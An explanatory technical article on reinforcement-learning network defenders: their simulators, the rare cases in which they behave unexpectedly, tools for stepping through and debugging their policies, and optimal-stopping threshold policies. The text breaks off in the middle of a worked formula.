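# Examining how learned network defenders respond to intrusions, and why their behaviour in rare cases is hard to audit

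## Learned defenders and what it means to examine one

A learned network defender is a program that has learned through training, rather than from hand-written rules, when and how to act against an intruder in a computer network. It is usually a neural network, and it usually learns by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error against a numerical reward. Researchers call the field autonomous cyber defence. Its main appeal is speed, because an intruder can get from the first machine to the last within minutes, faster than human analysts can follow.

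Nobody can read the resulting rule off the neural network's weights. Researchers mostly judge a defender by its average score over many simulated attacks, but they can learn little from an average about how it behaves in situations that come up once in a thousand runs, or that no test has yet produced. An organisation would want to know how the defender handles those situations before letting it disconnect servers.

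### One intrusion and the responses to it

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) follows a single attack through a test network of eight machines: two public web servers, a time server, a database server, an internal web server and three staff workstations. The attack begins with reconnaissance, when an outside scanner finds one of the public servers. The intruder then exploits a known flaw in that server's WordPress backup software, which lets them run commands on the server. The only sign of this is one alert, which looks like the alerts for every other malformed request that morning.

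From this foothold, the intruder guesses a password and logs in to an ordinary user's account on the time server. Any user can edit a maintenance script there, but the machine runs it with full administrator rights ("root" access), so the intruder rewrites the script and waits for its next scheduled run. With root access, the intruder finds a database password in a file, moves to the database server and does the damage by copying out its tables.

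Ordinary work continues during the intrusion, so every rise in the number of alerts has a plausible innocent explanation. An administrator's routine health check produces a port scan, which checks what services a machine offers and looks exactly like reconnaissance. A backup job logs in to the time server while the intruder is logged in there too. The internal web server queries the database during the theft.

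A defender in this position has only a few possible responses. The table adds restoring a machine, which Du and Kiekintveld's defender cannot do but most others can.

| Response | Effect on an intruder | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Cuts it off from the rest of the network | Drops active sessions and makes its services unreachable |
| Reboot it | Clears whatever the intruder keeps only in memory | Ends active sessions |
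| Restore it to a clean state | Removes the intruder, root access included | Downtime |
| Log in more detail | None directly, but later alerts carry more information | None |
| Plant a decoy | Exposes or delays an intruder who takes the bait, and may drive off a wary one | Usually small |
| Wait | None | None, unless an attack is under way |

Isolating the first web server early would have stopped this attack, but it would also have cut off that server's users because of a single unremarkable alert. A defender that isolates servers on such evidence will often do so when nothing is wrong.

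### The vocabulary

A defender's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Some policies specify a single action. Others assign a probability to each possible action, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same defender can respond differently to the same evidence. An *episode* is one run of the test network from start to finish, divided into time steps. Du and Kiekintveld's episodes have 100 steps of five seconds each, so they last a little over eight minutes.

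The *true state* is the actual state of the network, for instance that an intruder has root on the time server. The *observation* is what the defender can see of it, such as counts of alerts, which machines are up, and whether anyone has touched a decoy. The *belief* is the probability that the defender's model assigns to an intrusion being under way, given all observations so far. A later section works through this calculation for one defender. Many neural policies don't compute a belief and instead map the observation directly to action probabilities, so an examiner can't look up how sure the defender was.

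Each step also yields a reward, normally a penalty for harm done by the attacker or by the defender itself. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the *return*, and a defender is usually scored by its average return over many episodes. A *trace* is the step-by-step record of an episode: true state, observations, actions and rewards. Test networks do not always provide traces. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) had to build their own recorder for *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* because the benchmark's evaluation script stored neither the true state nor the reward at each step.

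The standard mathematical frame for all this is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write it as a list of seven things:

(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

S is the set of possible true states, and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. R is the set of possible rewards. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each observation, given the state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones during training. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

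"Partially observed" means that different true states can produce the same observation. The attacker has no separate entry in the list because its habits, like those of ordinary users, are part of P. A different attacker therefore changes P, and the policy is then applied to a different problem from the one it learned to solve.

Reinforcement learning starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The training program runs episodes, compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions that did better than predicted become more likely in similar situations. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained each of their defenders for the CAGE 2 network (described below) for 2.5 million steps. They repeated the training 25 times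 for every reward scheme they tested, because two runs with the same setup can produce different policies. No one tells the program what a port scan is. The weights reflect only which actions tended to come before smaller penalties in the situations that arose during training. In other situations, the policy still outputs an action, but it is extrapolating from those it was trained on.

### The test networks

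Mistakes made during trial-and-error training could disrupt a live network, so researchers use substitutes. A *simulator* computes a network's behaviour from a model. An *emulator* runs real software on virtual machines or containers, which is slower but more realistic.

The best-known simulator is CybORG, which is used in the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. A defence research partnership of the UK, the USA, Canada, Australia and New Zealand runs them (*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, 2025).

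**CAGE 2**, the second challenge, has 13 machines in three subnets: user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational subnet containing the server the attacker wants to disrupt. The observation is a string of 52 bits, four per machine. The bits record whether someone has scanned or exploited the machine and what level of access the attacker has there, which can be "unknown". Foley, Hicks and colleagues (2022) describe the same encoding for the first challenge in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*. The defender chooses among 145 actions. It can sleep, monitor the whole network, or apply one of eleven actions to one of the 13 machines: analyse it, remove an intruder, restore the machine, or plant one of eight kinds of decoy.

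*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the two scripted attackers. B-line knows the network layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the network and works through each subnet before moving to the next. A third script, Sleep, never attacks and is used to check whether a defender leaves a quiet network alone. At each step, the reward function subtracts 0.1 for each user machine on which the attacker has root (except one permanent foothold), 1 for each server on which the attacker has root, 1 if the defender restores a machine, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Restoring a workstation therefore carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder with root on it for ten steps. Every policy trained on this reward has learned that trade-off, which a given organisation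 may or may not accept.

Nobody examines even this small network by listing cases, because there are too many. Fifty-two bits allow about 4.5 quadrillion patterns. The official evaluation ran each defender for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps) against each of the three scripts, for a total of 540,000 steps. Many of the patterns can never occur, but those that can still far outnumber the steps in the evaluation.

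**MiniCAGE.** Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found faults in the original CAGE 2 code. Some defensive actions did not work as labelled, some successful attacks did not appear in the observations, and only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty. They released a corrected version and a lightweight rewrite, MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel. MiniCAGE reduces the eight decoy actions to one per machine. To check the rewrite, they ran six pairings of attacker and defender for 500 episodes each in both versions, and the total rewards matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that averages carry over, but weaker evidence about rare situations, because these barely affect the total reward.

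*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (2022) introduced Yawning Titan, a deliberately abstract simulator. It represents a network as a graph of nodes, each with a vulnerability score and a marker showing whether the attacker controls it. Bates and colleagues used lines of 2 to 50 nodes, an attacker that strikes on 90% of steps, and a defender that can scan, restore a node and, in some runs, place a decoy. The simulator's simplicity makes it possible to see why a policy behaves as it does, but it also leaves out much of what a real network contains.

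**CAGE 4.** The fourth challenge, from 2024, divides a larger network among five defenders over episodes of 500 steps. Simulated employees work on the machines, and if one opens a phishing email, a new attacker may appear. According to *Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), the attackers always keep a foothold in a contractor's network, and the defenders cannot clear it. A Restore occupies its defender for five steps and a Remove for three. Researchers compare new defenders against two reference defenders with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

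**Cyberwheel** is a training environment that Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and described in *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024). Users can change the network's size and layout through configuration files. The defender observes attacks through simulated detectors, which can miss an attack, add noise or raise a false alarm. Each defensive action can carry a one-off penalty and a recurring one. Cyberwheel also includes an emulator.

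### Four meanings of "edge case"

Here, an edge case is a situation that tests rarely or never reach, so nobody knows much about what the policy does in it. The term covers four different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

A situation can be *rare in training*. Foley and colleagues trained one defender only against B-line. Its average return was -10.80 against B-line but -61.05 against Meander, which is one of the two standard attackers but was absent from this defender's training. Wider training is the natural remedy, and they got good results from a controller that learned to choose between two specialists.

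A situation can be *rare in operation*, on the real network or its stand-in, even if training covered everything else well. In CAGE 2, an exploit normally gives the attacker ordinary access, and gaining root takes another step, but occasionally the exploit gives root at once. The Remove action carries no penalty but fails against an intruder with root, so a defender that had learned to answer every exploit with Remove would fail in those episodes. The event occurs in ordinary play and has little effect on the average. Finding out how the policy handles it takes either very many runs or runs that force it to happen.

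Some situations arise only with an unusual attacker. Suppose an intruder gains root access to an enterprise server and then does nothing for fifty steps. B-line would continue towards its target and Meander would move on to the next machine, so standard test episodes will never include this inactivity, however many are run. Its absence from the tests does not make it unlikely in practice, since a human adversary who discovers that it works can choose it every time. Hicks and colleagues warn that training against fixed attackers alone is likely to produce policies that fail to generalise, and recommend attackers that vary and adapt. An examiner therefore has to search for the damaging behaviour rather than rely on episodes sampled from the scripted attackers.

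Finally, an attack can be *indistinguishable from a normal case* in what the defender observes. The administrator's port scan and the intruder's port scan differ in the true state but produce the same observation, so a policy that acts on that observation alone must treat them alike. Training settles on the response that is best for the simulator's mixture of the two, and more training only reinforces it. If the mixture on a live network is different, that response may be wrong there even though the policy is optimal by its training score. More information, such as a longer history of observations or more detailed logs, can help.

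The categories overlap. The intruder who lies still for fifty steps is unusual, and may also be impossible to tell from a quiet afternoon.

### Scoring, explaining, auditing and verifying

Suppose a defender restores the database server on an afternoon when nothing seems to be happening. We can investigate this in several ways, each suited to a different question.

*Scoring* subtracts the penalty for the restore and averages it with everything else. This makes defenders easy to rank, but the ranking is only as good as the reward function. Hicks and colleagues point out that an average return shows how well a policy has optimised that function, but not whether the function was right. They want evaluators to also examine how often attackers reach each machine and where in the network the defender acts.

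*Explaining* an action means looking for what in the input produced it. For example, an alert on a neighbouring machine might have raised the probability of a restore from 2% to 70%. An explanation can be accurate even when the decision was bad, because it describes the policy and doesn't establish whether an intruder was there.

*Auditing* means checking the record against the facts. An auditor with traces can see whether an intruder controlled the server at that moment, how many of the defender's other restores were on machines that needed them, and whether the score measured what its readers assumed. However, an audit can only cover episodes that someone ran.

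*Verifying* means proving that a stated property holds in every case of a given kind, for example that the policy never restores the database server while that server's alert count is zero. Unlike the other three methods, verification covers cases nobody has run. But the proof applies only to the stated property, and if that property concerns what happens on the network after the policy acts, the proof holds only within the model of the network it assumes.

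### What runs on real networks today

Security teams commonly automate their responses with playbooks, fixed procedures that isolate or rebuild a machine without waiting for a person when an alert matches a known signature. Rice and colleagues, writing in November 2026, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and they note that surveys of the field place this approach at the research stage. Their statement is about how a system chooses its response, so it doesn't cover machine learning that only detects attacks.

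Other work from the autumn of 2026 is consistent with this. Du and Kiekintveld describe training in an "operational network", which they define as an emulated network with real software and simulated users, explicitly excluding production networks. They avoid simulators because policies perform worse when moved out of them, and they cite a 66% success rate for policies transferred from the original CybORG simulator to its matching emulator.

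*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the most realistic trial, run on 37 virtual machines in a facility of the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The earlier trials of this kind that Nyberg and colleagues found had used fewer than ten. An automated attacker had two hours, simulated employees generated everyday activity, and the defenders could shut machines down or disconnect them. One defender that had learned in a simulator consistently beat a hand-written rule on total cost and kept the attacker from completing its route. The rule also blocked the attack effectively, but it reacted to every alert and took much of the network out of service. Five people with experience in log analysis did the same job at the lowest total cost. The automated defenders did worse than these people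 on false alarms, where harmless activity looks like an attack. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the approach needs significant work before it is of practical use.

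## Stepping through an attack with a policy debugger

A total cost or an average return can reveal that a defender raises too many false alarms. To find out why, someone has to compare what the defender had observed when it raised them with what the attacker was doing. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies*, describe a tool they built for this at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden. It works like a software debugger, which lets developers halt their code at a chosen line and read the value of every variable. Its user can halt an episode at a chosen time step and read the defender's belief, its observation and the probability that it will act.

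### The parts of the tool

The tool is built on a training system made up of an emulator and a simulator. The emulator runs a copy of an organisation's network, including web servers, databases and an intrusion detection system (software that raises alerts about suspicious traffic). Hammar and Stadler run attacks and responses in the emulator and record the resulting metrics and logs. They use these records to estimate how many alerts and login attempts to expect with and without an intruder. They then train the policy in the simulator, which uses these estimates. The trained policy is a neural network that takes in the metrics and outputs a probability for each action.

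A database stores the traces from the emulator, and a server keeps the trained policy in memory. The user works in a web browser, which requests each step's data and the policy's output on it from the server. The episode can be a stored trace from the emulator or a simulated one. The user sees the policy's action probabilities at each step, whereas an ordinary log contains only the action that was drawn. If the defender had a 40% chance of blocking all traffic but drew a different action, the log would show an uneventful step.

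The left side of the screen shows the defender's view. Its upper plot traces the defender's belief over time and the probability that the defender acts at each step. The lower plot shows the distribution of the metrics the defender observes. The right side shows the attacker's view on a map of the network. A user can therefore see that the attacker has just broken into a server while the defender's plots remain flat.

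### A port scan, a ping scan and a long silence

Hammar and Stadler report three findings from stepping through an episode. When the attacker explores the network with a port scan, the metrics spike and the defender takes a defensive action with high probability. When the attacker uses a ping scan, which only checks whether each address has a machine, the metrics do not change and the defender does not detect it. If the attacker stays passive for a long time, the defender can mistake regular client traffic for an attack and take defensive actions against it.

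The two scans serve the same purpose for the attacker, so the contrast between them suggests that this defender responds to noise rather than to reconnaissance itself. That works on the KTH network, where the emulated clients browse, log in and query databases but do not scan ports. On the network that Du and Kiekintveld describe, an administrator's health check includes a port scan, and a policy that responds to noise in the same way might well interrupt service when the check runs.

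The missed ping scan looks like normal activity in the defender's observations, so more training would not help. A sensor that registers pings might not be enough either, because one of the emulated clients also uses ICMP, the protocol behind ping.

Hammar and Stadler do not report how many episodes they opened, how often the error occurred or how long they meant by "a long time".

### The intrusion model

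The mathematics behind the belief plot is in a companion paper, *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022), which models the attack with only three true states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, and ended. Every episode starts without an intrusion. At each 30-second step, an intrusion begins with probability p = 0.01, so the average wait is 100 steps, or 50 minutes. The intrusion then continues until the defender has used up its defensive actions, which ends the episode.

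The emulated defender has at most three such actions and must take them in a fixed order. It can revoke user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts, then drop traffic from addresses that the detection system has flagged, and finally block all incoming traffic at the gateway. Blocking all incoming traffic stops any attack from outside, but it also stops the service. Because the order is fixed, the policy determines only when to take each action.

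At each step the defender observes the numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and how many defensive actions it has left. Hammar and Stadler estimated the distribution of the alert, warning and login counts from 21,000 emulated steps, separately for steps with and without an intrusion. The defender receives one point for each step of uninterrupted service, a penalty for each step under intrusion, and a bonus for a defensive action taken during an intrusion.

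The belief b is easier to follow as odds, o = b/(1 − b). A belief of 50% gives odds of 1, and a belief of 75% gives odds of 3. Two things change the odds while the defender waits.

After one time step, the probability that an intrusion is under way is b + (1 − b)p, since it was either already under way or has just started. The probability that there is still no intrusion is (1 − b)(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives new odds of (o + p)/(1 − p), which are always higher than the old odds.

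Then the new counts arrive. Let LR, the likelihood ratio, be the probability of those counts during an intrusion divided by their probability without one. An LR of 20 means that the counts are 20 times as likely if an intruder is present, and an LR below 1 is evidence that there is none. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by LR:

new o = LR × (o + p)/(1 − p)

Odds o convert back to a belief b through b = o/(1 + o). The same formula applies after any defensive action except the last, because in this model the earlier actions neither end the intrusion nor change the counts.

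The following trace illustrates the formula. Its likelihood ratios are invented and do not come from the demonstration.

| Point in the episode | LR | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about 20 quiet steps | 0.8 each | 0.042 | 4% |
| First step of a noisy scan | 20 | 1.05 | 51% |
| Second step of the scan | 20 | 21.5 | 96% |
| Next quiet step | 0.8 | 17.4 | 95% |
| Tenth quiet step after the scan | 0.8 each | 2.6 | 72% |

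On quiet steps, the passage of time raises the belief and the lack of alerts lowers it, and the two effects balance at about 4%. A single noisy step raises the belief to about 50%, and a second raises it to nearly 100%. If quiet steps follow, the belief falls slowly, staying above 75% for nine steps, or four and a half minutes. If harmless traffic caused the noisy steps, a defender that acts at that level could still interrupt service after the traffic had returned to normal.

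### How a quiet network can look like an attack

The same formula offers one possible explanation for the passive-attacker error, whose cause Hammar and Stadler do not give. If the counts are equally likely with and without an intruder, LR = 1 at every step, and only the passage of time changes the odds, always raising them. The belief after t steps is then 1 − 0.99^t, which reaches 50% after 69 steps and passes 75% after 138 steps, or 69 minutes, without any evidence of an attack.

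The 75% figure comes from the companion paper, where a comparison defender acts at that fixed level of belief. Hammar and Stadler chose the level by trying different settings. Their learned policies have their own thresholds, so the drift may trigger one of them at an earlier or later step.

The rising belief is correct within the model. By step 138, an intrusion has begun in three-quarters of simulated episodes, if the defender has not ended them first. In the other quarter, the attacker is still outside, and the defender acts against ordinary clients.

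Drift would also explain why client traffic appears to trigger the error. When the belief is at its resting level of 4%, a single step needs an LR of about 57 to push it past 75%. Once the belief has drifted up to 50%, an LR of 3 is enough, and a busy minute of client traffic could easily produce that. A user who opened the episode at that step would see a small rise in traffic and a defensive action, and would have to scroll back half an hour to find the cause.

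Quiet steps keep the belief in an intrusion low only if they count as strong enough evidence against one. The belief settles at about 9% if every quiet step has an LR of 0.9, at 19% if the LR is 0.95, and at 49% if it is 0.98. With an LR of 0.99 or higher, the belief keeps climbing towards certainty. A small error in the estimated distributions could therefore make a patient defender eventually act without evidence of an intrusion.

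Some results in the companion paper fit this account. Hammar and Stadler trained policies against three scripted attackers. The novice scans ports and guesses passwords, which sets off many alerts. The two more skilled attackers use ping scans, and the most skilled one avoids guessing passwords. The counts during these two attackers' intrusions mostly overlap with the counts on a normal day, so many observations should have an LR near 1. The policies trained against them were also more likely to act before any intrusion had started, which Hammar and Stadler attribute to the smaller number of alerts. Drift may explain how fewer alerts lead to early action, but a weak signal could also cause it in other ways.

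The neural network may instead have been extrapolating. The demonstrated policy takes in metrics rather than a computed belief, and long silences are uncommon in training. Only about 5% of simulated intrusions would start after step 300, and an episode that the defender ends early never gets that far. The tool's belief plot could help separate the two explanations. A steady climb in belief before the defensive action would point to drift, while a low, flat belief with a sudden jump in the probability of acting would point to extrapolation.

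If drift is the cause, the defender's behaviour depends heavily on p, which Hammar and Stadler set by assumption. Their value corresponds to one intrusion every 50 minutes, which is convenient for training but far more frequent than most organisations experience. With p set to one intrusion a year, the climb to 75% on uninformative counts would take almost 17 months.

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) tests what happens when p is wrong. CSLE is a platform for training and testing learned defenders, and it contains the same intrusion model. Hammar kept p at 0.01 in the emulated network and varied it in the simulator where the defender trained. Small errors in p made the simulator noticeably worse at predicting the defender's score, but the score the defender achieved in the emulator changed little. This is reassuring about average performance, but the average could stay nearly constant while false alarms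 after long silences became more or less common.

### What stepping through an episode can establish

The method is useful because it shows the order of events. In a trace, the user can check whether the defender's belief rose before it acted, which counts rose before the belief, and how far the attacker had got by then. An average can't show whether the defender acted because its belief had risen or acted at about the right time for some other reason. The user can also change one detail, such as the type of scan, and replay the attack, which comes close to a controlled experiment.

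However, the user learns only about the episodes they open. The learned policies in the companion paper prevented nearly every intrusion and seldom acted too early, so an episode picked at random would normally show a success. Each evaluation in that paper used 500 simulated episodes and 5 emulated ones. Intrusions start after an average of 100 steps, so 500 episodes contain about 50,000 steps. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take almost 140 hours, and even that would not rule out a sufficiently rare failure.

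The demonstration also does not show whether other people could use the tool to find faults. Hammar and Stadler report no user study, and they found the passive-attacker error themselves, in a policy they had trained and on a network they had built.

### Later tools

The KTH tool is now the "strategy debugger" in CSLE, and it still splits the screen between defender and attacker. Hammar compares CSLE with 18 other platforms for training security policies, including CybORG, Yawning Titan and Cyberwheel, and credits none of the others with a management system for automating experiments and debugging strategies. Hammar developed CSLE, and the comparison does not cover separate tools that researchers have written for the other platforms. For example, *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) plots the alternating moves of attacker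 and defender within a single CAGE 2 episode. *MininetGym* (Finistrella, Mariani and Zambonelli, 2026) presents a dashboard that shows network traffic and learning agents' decisions live during training.

Visual inspection is also a small field outside security. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only 10 works on it, fewer than for any other type of policy explanation it classifies.

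*ORCAID* (2026) describes a newer tool that is not restricted to recorded episodes. It works on an approximation of the policy that divides the possible situations into regions, with a simple formula for the action in each. The user can set up any valid situation by hand, for instance by posing a simulated robot, and see which region it falls in and which formula applies. An equivalent for network defence would let an examiner construct a rare case instead of waiting for one. It would be harder to build, because a defender that keeps a belief responds to a whole history of observations, and the examiner would have to invent a plausible history.

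### Whether such tools help people find faults

The best evidence comes from simulated driving. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) tested a visualisation of a learned driving policy on 68 students. Half had the full tool, which maps crashes and near-crashes and shows speeds and intended moves. The others could step through the same kind of traces without these aids.

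The students first classified situations the researchers had selected, for example as an avoidable accident or a near miss that ended well by luck. Those with the full tool did better on most questions, but no difference was statistically significant. The students then had 30 minutes to find and explain their own example of each of seven types of situation. Those with the full tool did clearly better on this task. They gave about 15% more correct answers, and about 90% of their correct answers came with an accurate explanation, a 22% improvement on the comparison group.

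The comparison group is more instructive for a policy debugger, since its members had roughly what a plain replay tool offers. An overview that led people to the critical moments is what helped. The KTH tool shows more at each step than that group had, including the belief and the probability of acting, but Hammar and Stadler describe no comparable overview across episodes.

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, use searches to address the same difficulty. They point out that users of an earlier interface could pause a recording and ask about the action at that moment, but had to scan the whole recording to find a moment worth asking about. In ASQ-IT, the user describes a clip by how it starts, how it ends and what must hold or change in between. The program translates the description into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. It then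 reads the recording forwards until the pattern is complete, and backwards to find where it began. Searches took about 0.2 seconds on average because the program reads the recording at most twice.

The same approach would suit the passive-attacker error. A query for "no intrusion until the defender blocks the gateway" would retrieve every recorded episode in which the defender needlessly cut off its clients. The examiner would not need to guess that long silences were the trigger. Like any search of recordings, though, the query could not find a failure that was never recorded.

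To test whether searching helps, Amitai and colleagues planted a fault in a driving policy. Whenever the car was in a particular lane and above another car on the screen, a second policy took over and tried to collide with other cars. Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI saw two clips of the fault and had to work out what triggered it. Eight searched for more clips with ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important. Four of the eight and one of the five identified the exact trigger in their final answer.

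The groups were too small for a firm conclusion, and the comparison is less one-sided than the final answers suggest. Before using their tools to check their guesses, the students with selected clips averaged 2.0 out of 3 and the ASQ-IT group averaged 1.0. Afterwards, the averages were 1.4 and 1.9. Some students with selected clips had dropped a correct idea because they could not find the clips they needed to test it. The students also knew that there was a fault and what it looked like, which an examiner of a new network defender would not know.

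*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes a case study in which AI experts used a visual tool to find previously unknown flaws in an agent that chooses each action by building a tree of possible futures. The experts inspected the tree and used common sense to identify flawed predictions. A network defender that maps observations straight to action probabilities produces no such tree, so an examiner has fewer intermediate steps to check.

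Explanations can also mislead. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts saw car crashes caused by a learned policy. Some were told which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while others were told only which action to change. Both groups then diagnosed new crashes without help. They identified the correct action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%), but those given the fuller explanations reported significantly more confidence in their understanding. All three user studies involved driving, which most people already understand, and none tested security analysts. Before relying on a debugger, a team could run a similar trial by planting a known fault in a defender and seeing whether its own analysts find it.

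## Defenders whose rule can be read

The policy in the KTH debugger is a neural network, so users had to infer its rule from the episodes they opened. For the same intrusion model, Hammar and Stadler also trained policies that consist of one to three numerical thresholds. The defender acts when its belief in an intrusion reaches a threshold. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other policy does better in the model. An examiner can read such a policy in a few seconds but may still not know how it will behave on a network.

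### Continuing and stopping

The proof comes from optimal stopping, the branch of probability theory about when to stop waiting and act, such as when to sell an asset or replace a machine. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, first applied it to a defender whose only action was to close the gateway. They trained the defender with a general reinforcement learning algorithm, and the policies it learned turned out to be threshold policies.

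In the later model, the defender chooses at each step between *continue* and *stop*. A stop is the next action on the fixed list, which runs from revoking certificates to closing the gateway. L is the number of stops it takes to end the intrusion, and it depends on the attacker: one for the novice, two for the experienced attacker and three for the expert. The number of stops remaining is l. The rewards for one step are:

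| True state | Continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | 1 | 0 |
| Intrusion under way | 1 − 10/L | 50/(4l) |

Against the expert, the defender loses about 2.3 points for each step it waits during an intrusion, and gains 4.2, 6.3 and 12.5 points for the three stops. Needlessly revoking certificates forfeits only that step's one point of service, whereas needlessly closing the gateway ends the episode and forfeits all later service, about 100 steps on average.

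### The threshold theorem

Let b be the belief and α_l the threshold when l stops remain. The theorem states that an optimal policy exists with this form:

stop if and only if b ≥ α_l, where α_1 ≥ α_2 ≥ … ≥ α_L

Against the expert, the defender revokes certificates when its belief reaches α_3, blocks flagged addresses at α_2 and closes the gateway at α_1. The most disruptive action therefore requires at least as strong a belief as the others.

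The proof is short when only one stop remains. The value of a belief is the expected return of the best policy starting from it. Plotted against b, this value is convex, so it curves upwards or runs straight. The value of stopping immediately is a straight line. A convex curve that never falls below a line can touch it only along one unbroken stretch, and stopping is optimal on that stretch. At b = 1 the intrusion is certain and every step of waiting loses points, so the stretch extends to 1, and its lower end is the threshold.

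With several stops, the value of stopping is no longer a straight line, because the remaining stops also have value. Hammar and Stadler instead show that the advantage of stopping over continuing never falls as the belief b rises. The immediate part of this advantage is b(50/(4l) + 10/L) − 1, which increases with b. For the future part, they start with a value of zero for every belief and repeatedly recompute the values by looking one step further ahead. They show that each round preserves this pattern, and the values converge to the true ones. A similar argument gives the order of the thresholds.

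The proof for several stops requires the observations to satisfy a condition called total positivity of order 2, or TP2. If the possible observations are ranked from least to most alarming, TP2 means that the likelihood ratio never falls as one moves up the ranking. A defender with a higher belief can then expect more alarming observations, which raise its belief further.

The condition can fail even if intrusions produce more alerts overall. Suppose a nightly backup regularly sets off about 500 alerts. A count of 500 would then be weaker evidence of an intrusion than a count of 300, so ranking by alert count would violate the condition.

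Hammar and Stadler judged the condition reasonable after looking at their estimated distributions. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), revises and extends this work. In a related model with a single weighted alert count, TP2 amounts to about 241 million inequalities, almost all of which hold. The theorem requires all of them to hold, so if a few fail, the proof no longer guarantees that a threshold policy is the best, though it may still be excellent.

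### Learning the thresholds

The theorem shows that the thresholds exist but doesn't give their values. Hammar and Stadler find the values with T-SPSA, an algorithm that adjusts all the thresholds at once by comparing pairs of episodes. It stores each threshold as an unrestricted number θ and converts it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Suppose all three thresholds against the expert start at 50%, so each θ is 0. The algorithm tosses a coin for each threshold to decide whether to raise or lower it, and in the first round it moves each θ by 1. If the coins come up "raise" for the gateway and "lower" for the other two, it runs one episode with thresholds of 73%, 27% and 27%, and a second with the changes reversed, at 27%, 73% and 73%.

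Suppose the returns are 90 and 84 (invented figures). The first set did better, so the algorithm moves each θ slightly in the direction of that set. With Hammar and Stadler's settings, the new thresholds are about 55%, 45% and 45%. Both the trial changes and the adjustments shrink over time. Each update needs only two episodes, however many thresholds there are, but a single pair is noisy, so learning takes many rounds. The algorithm converges to a local optimum, which may not be the best overall, so Hammar and Stadler run it from several starting points.

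The resulting policy has a slightly softer threshold than the theorem's. If r is the odds of the belief divided by the odds of the threshold, the defender stops with probability r^20/(1 + r^20). With a threshold of 50%, this probability is about 2% per step at a belief of 45% and 98% at 55%. An examiner who treated 50% as a firm cutoff would be misled, because a belief that stayed at 45% would have an even chance of triggering the action within about 20 minutes.

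### How well the threshold policies performed

For each of the three scripted attackers, Hammar and Stadler trained a separate policy over 10,000 episodes and repeated the training with five random seeds. They tested the policies in both the simulator and the emulator during training.

They compared the learned policies with three fixed ones. The first stops whenever an alert appears. The second uses the recommendations of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, and counts every 100 packets Snort drops as one stop. The third is an ideal policy that knows when the intrusion starts. The learned policies came close to the ideal and did much better than the other two. They scored slightly lower in the emulator than in the simulator. They also did worse against the two stealthier attackers, partly because of the early actions already mentioned.

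Making the rule readable brought no noticeable loss of performance in this model. T-SPSA learned at most three numbers, whereas proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained a neural network with two layers of 32 units, which has 1,024 weights between those layers alone. Both came close to an optimal policy within an hour, and T-SPSA got there significantly faster. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which computes a policy from the model's probabilities, did not converge in the time measured.

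T-SPSA also outperformed Shiryaev's rule, the comparison defender with the single fixed threshold of 75%. Shiryaev's rule is a classical method for detecting a change in a stream of data. Hammar and Stadler attribute T-SPSA's better performance to its use of several thresholds. That can't explain any advantage against the novice, where one stop is enough and both methods use one threshold.

### What reading the thresholds leaves open

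An examiner who knows the thresholds can predict some of the defender's behaviour in every case, including untested ones. A stronger belief never makes the defender less likely to act, and a belief far below the threshold almost never triggers an action. The examiner can also check whether the learned thresholds follow the order given in the theorem, since T-SPSA does not enforce that order. But these guarantees only describe how the defender responds to its belief, and an organisation cares about what happens on its network.

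One difficulty is that an optimal threshold can produce behaviour that the organisation would reject. Take a defender with a single stop whose alerts carry no information at all. Stopping now earns 12.5b on average. Waiting one more step and then stopping earns

1 − 10b + 12.5(b + 0.01(1 − b))

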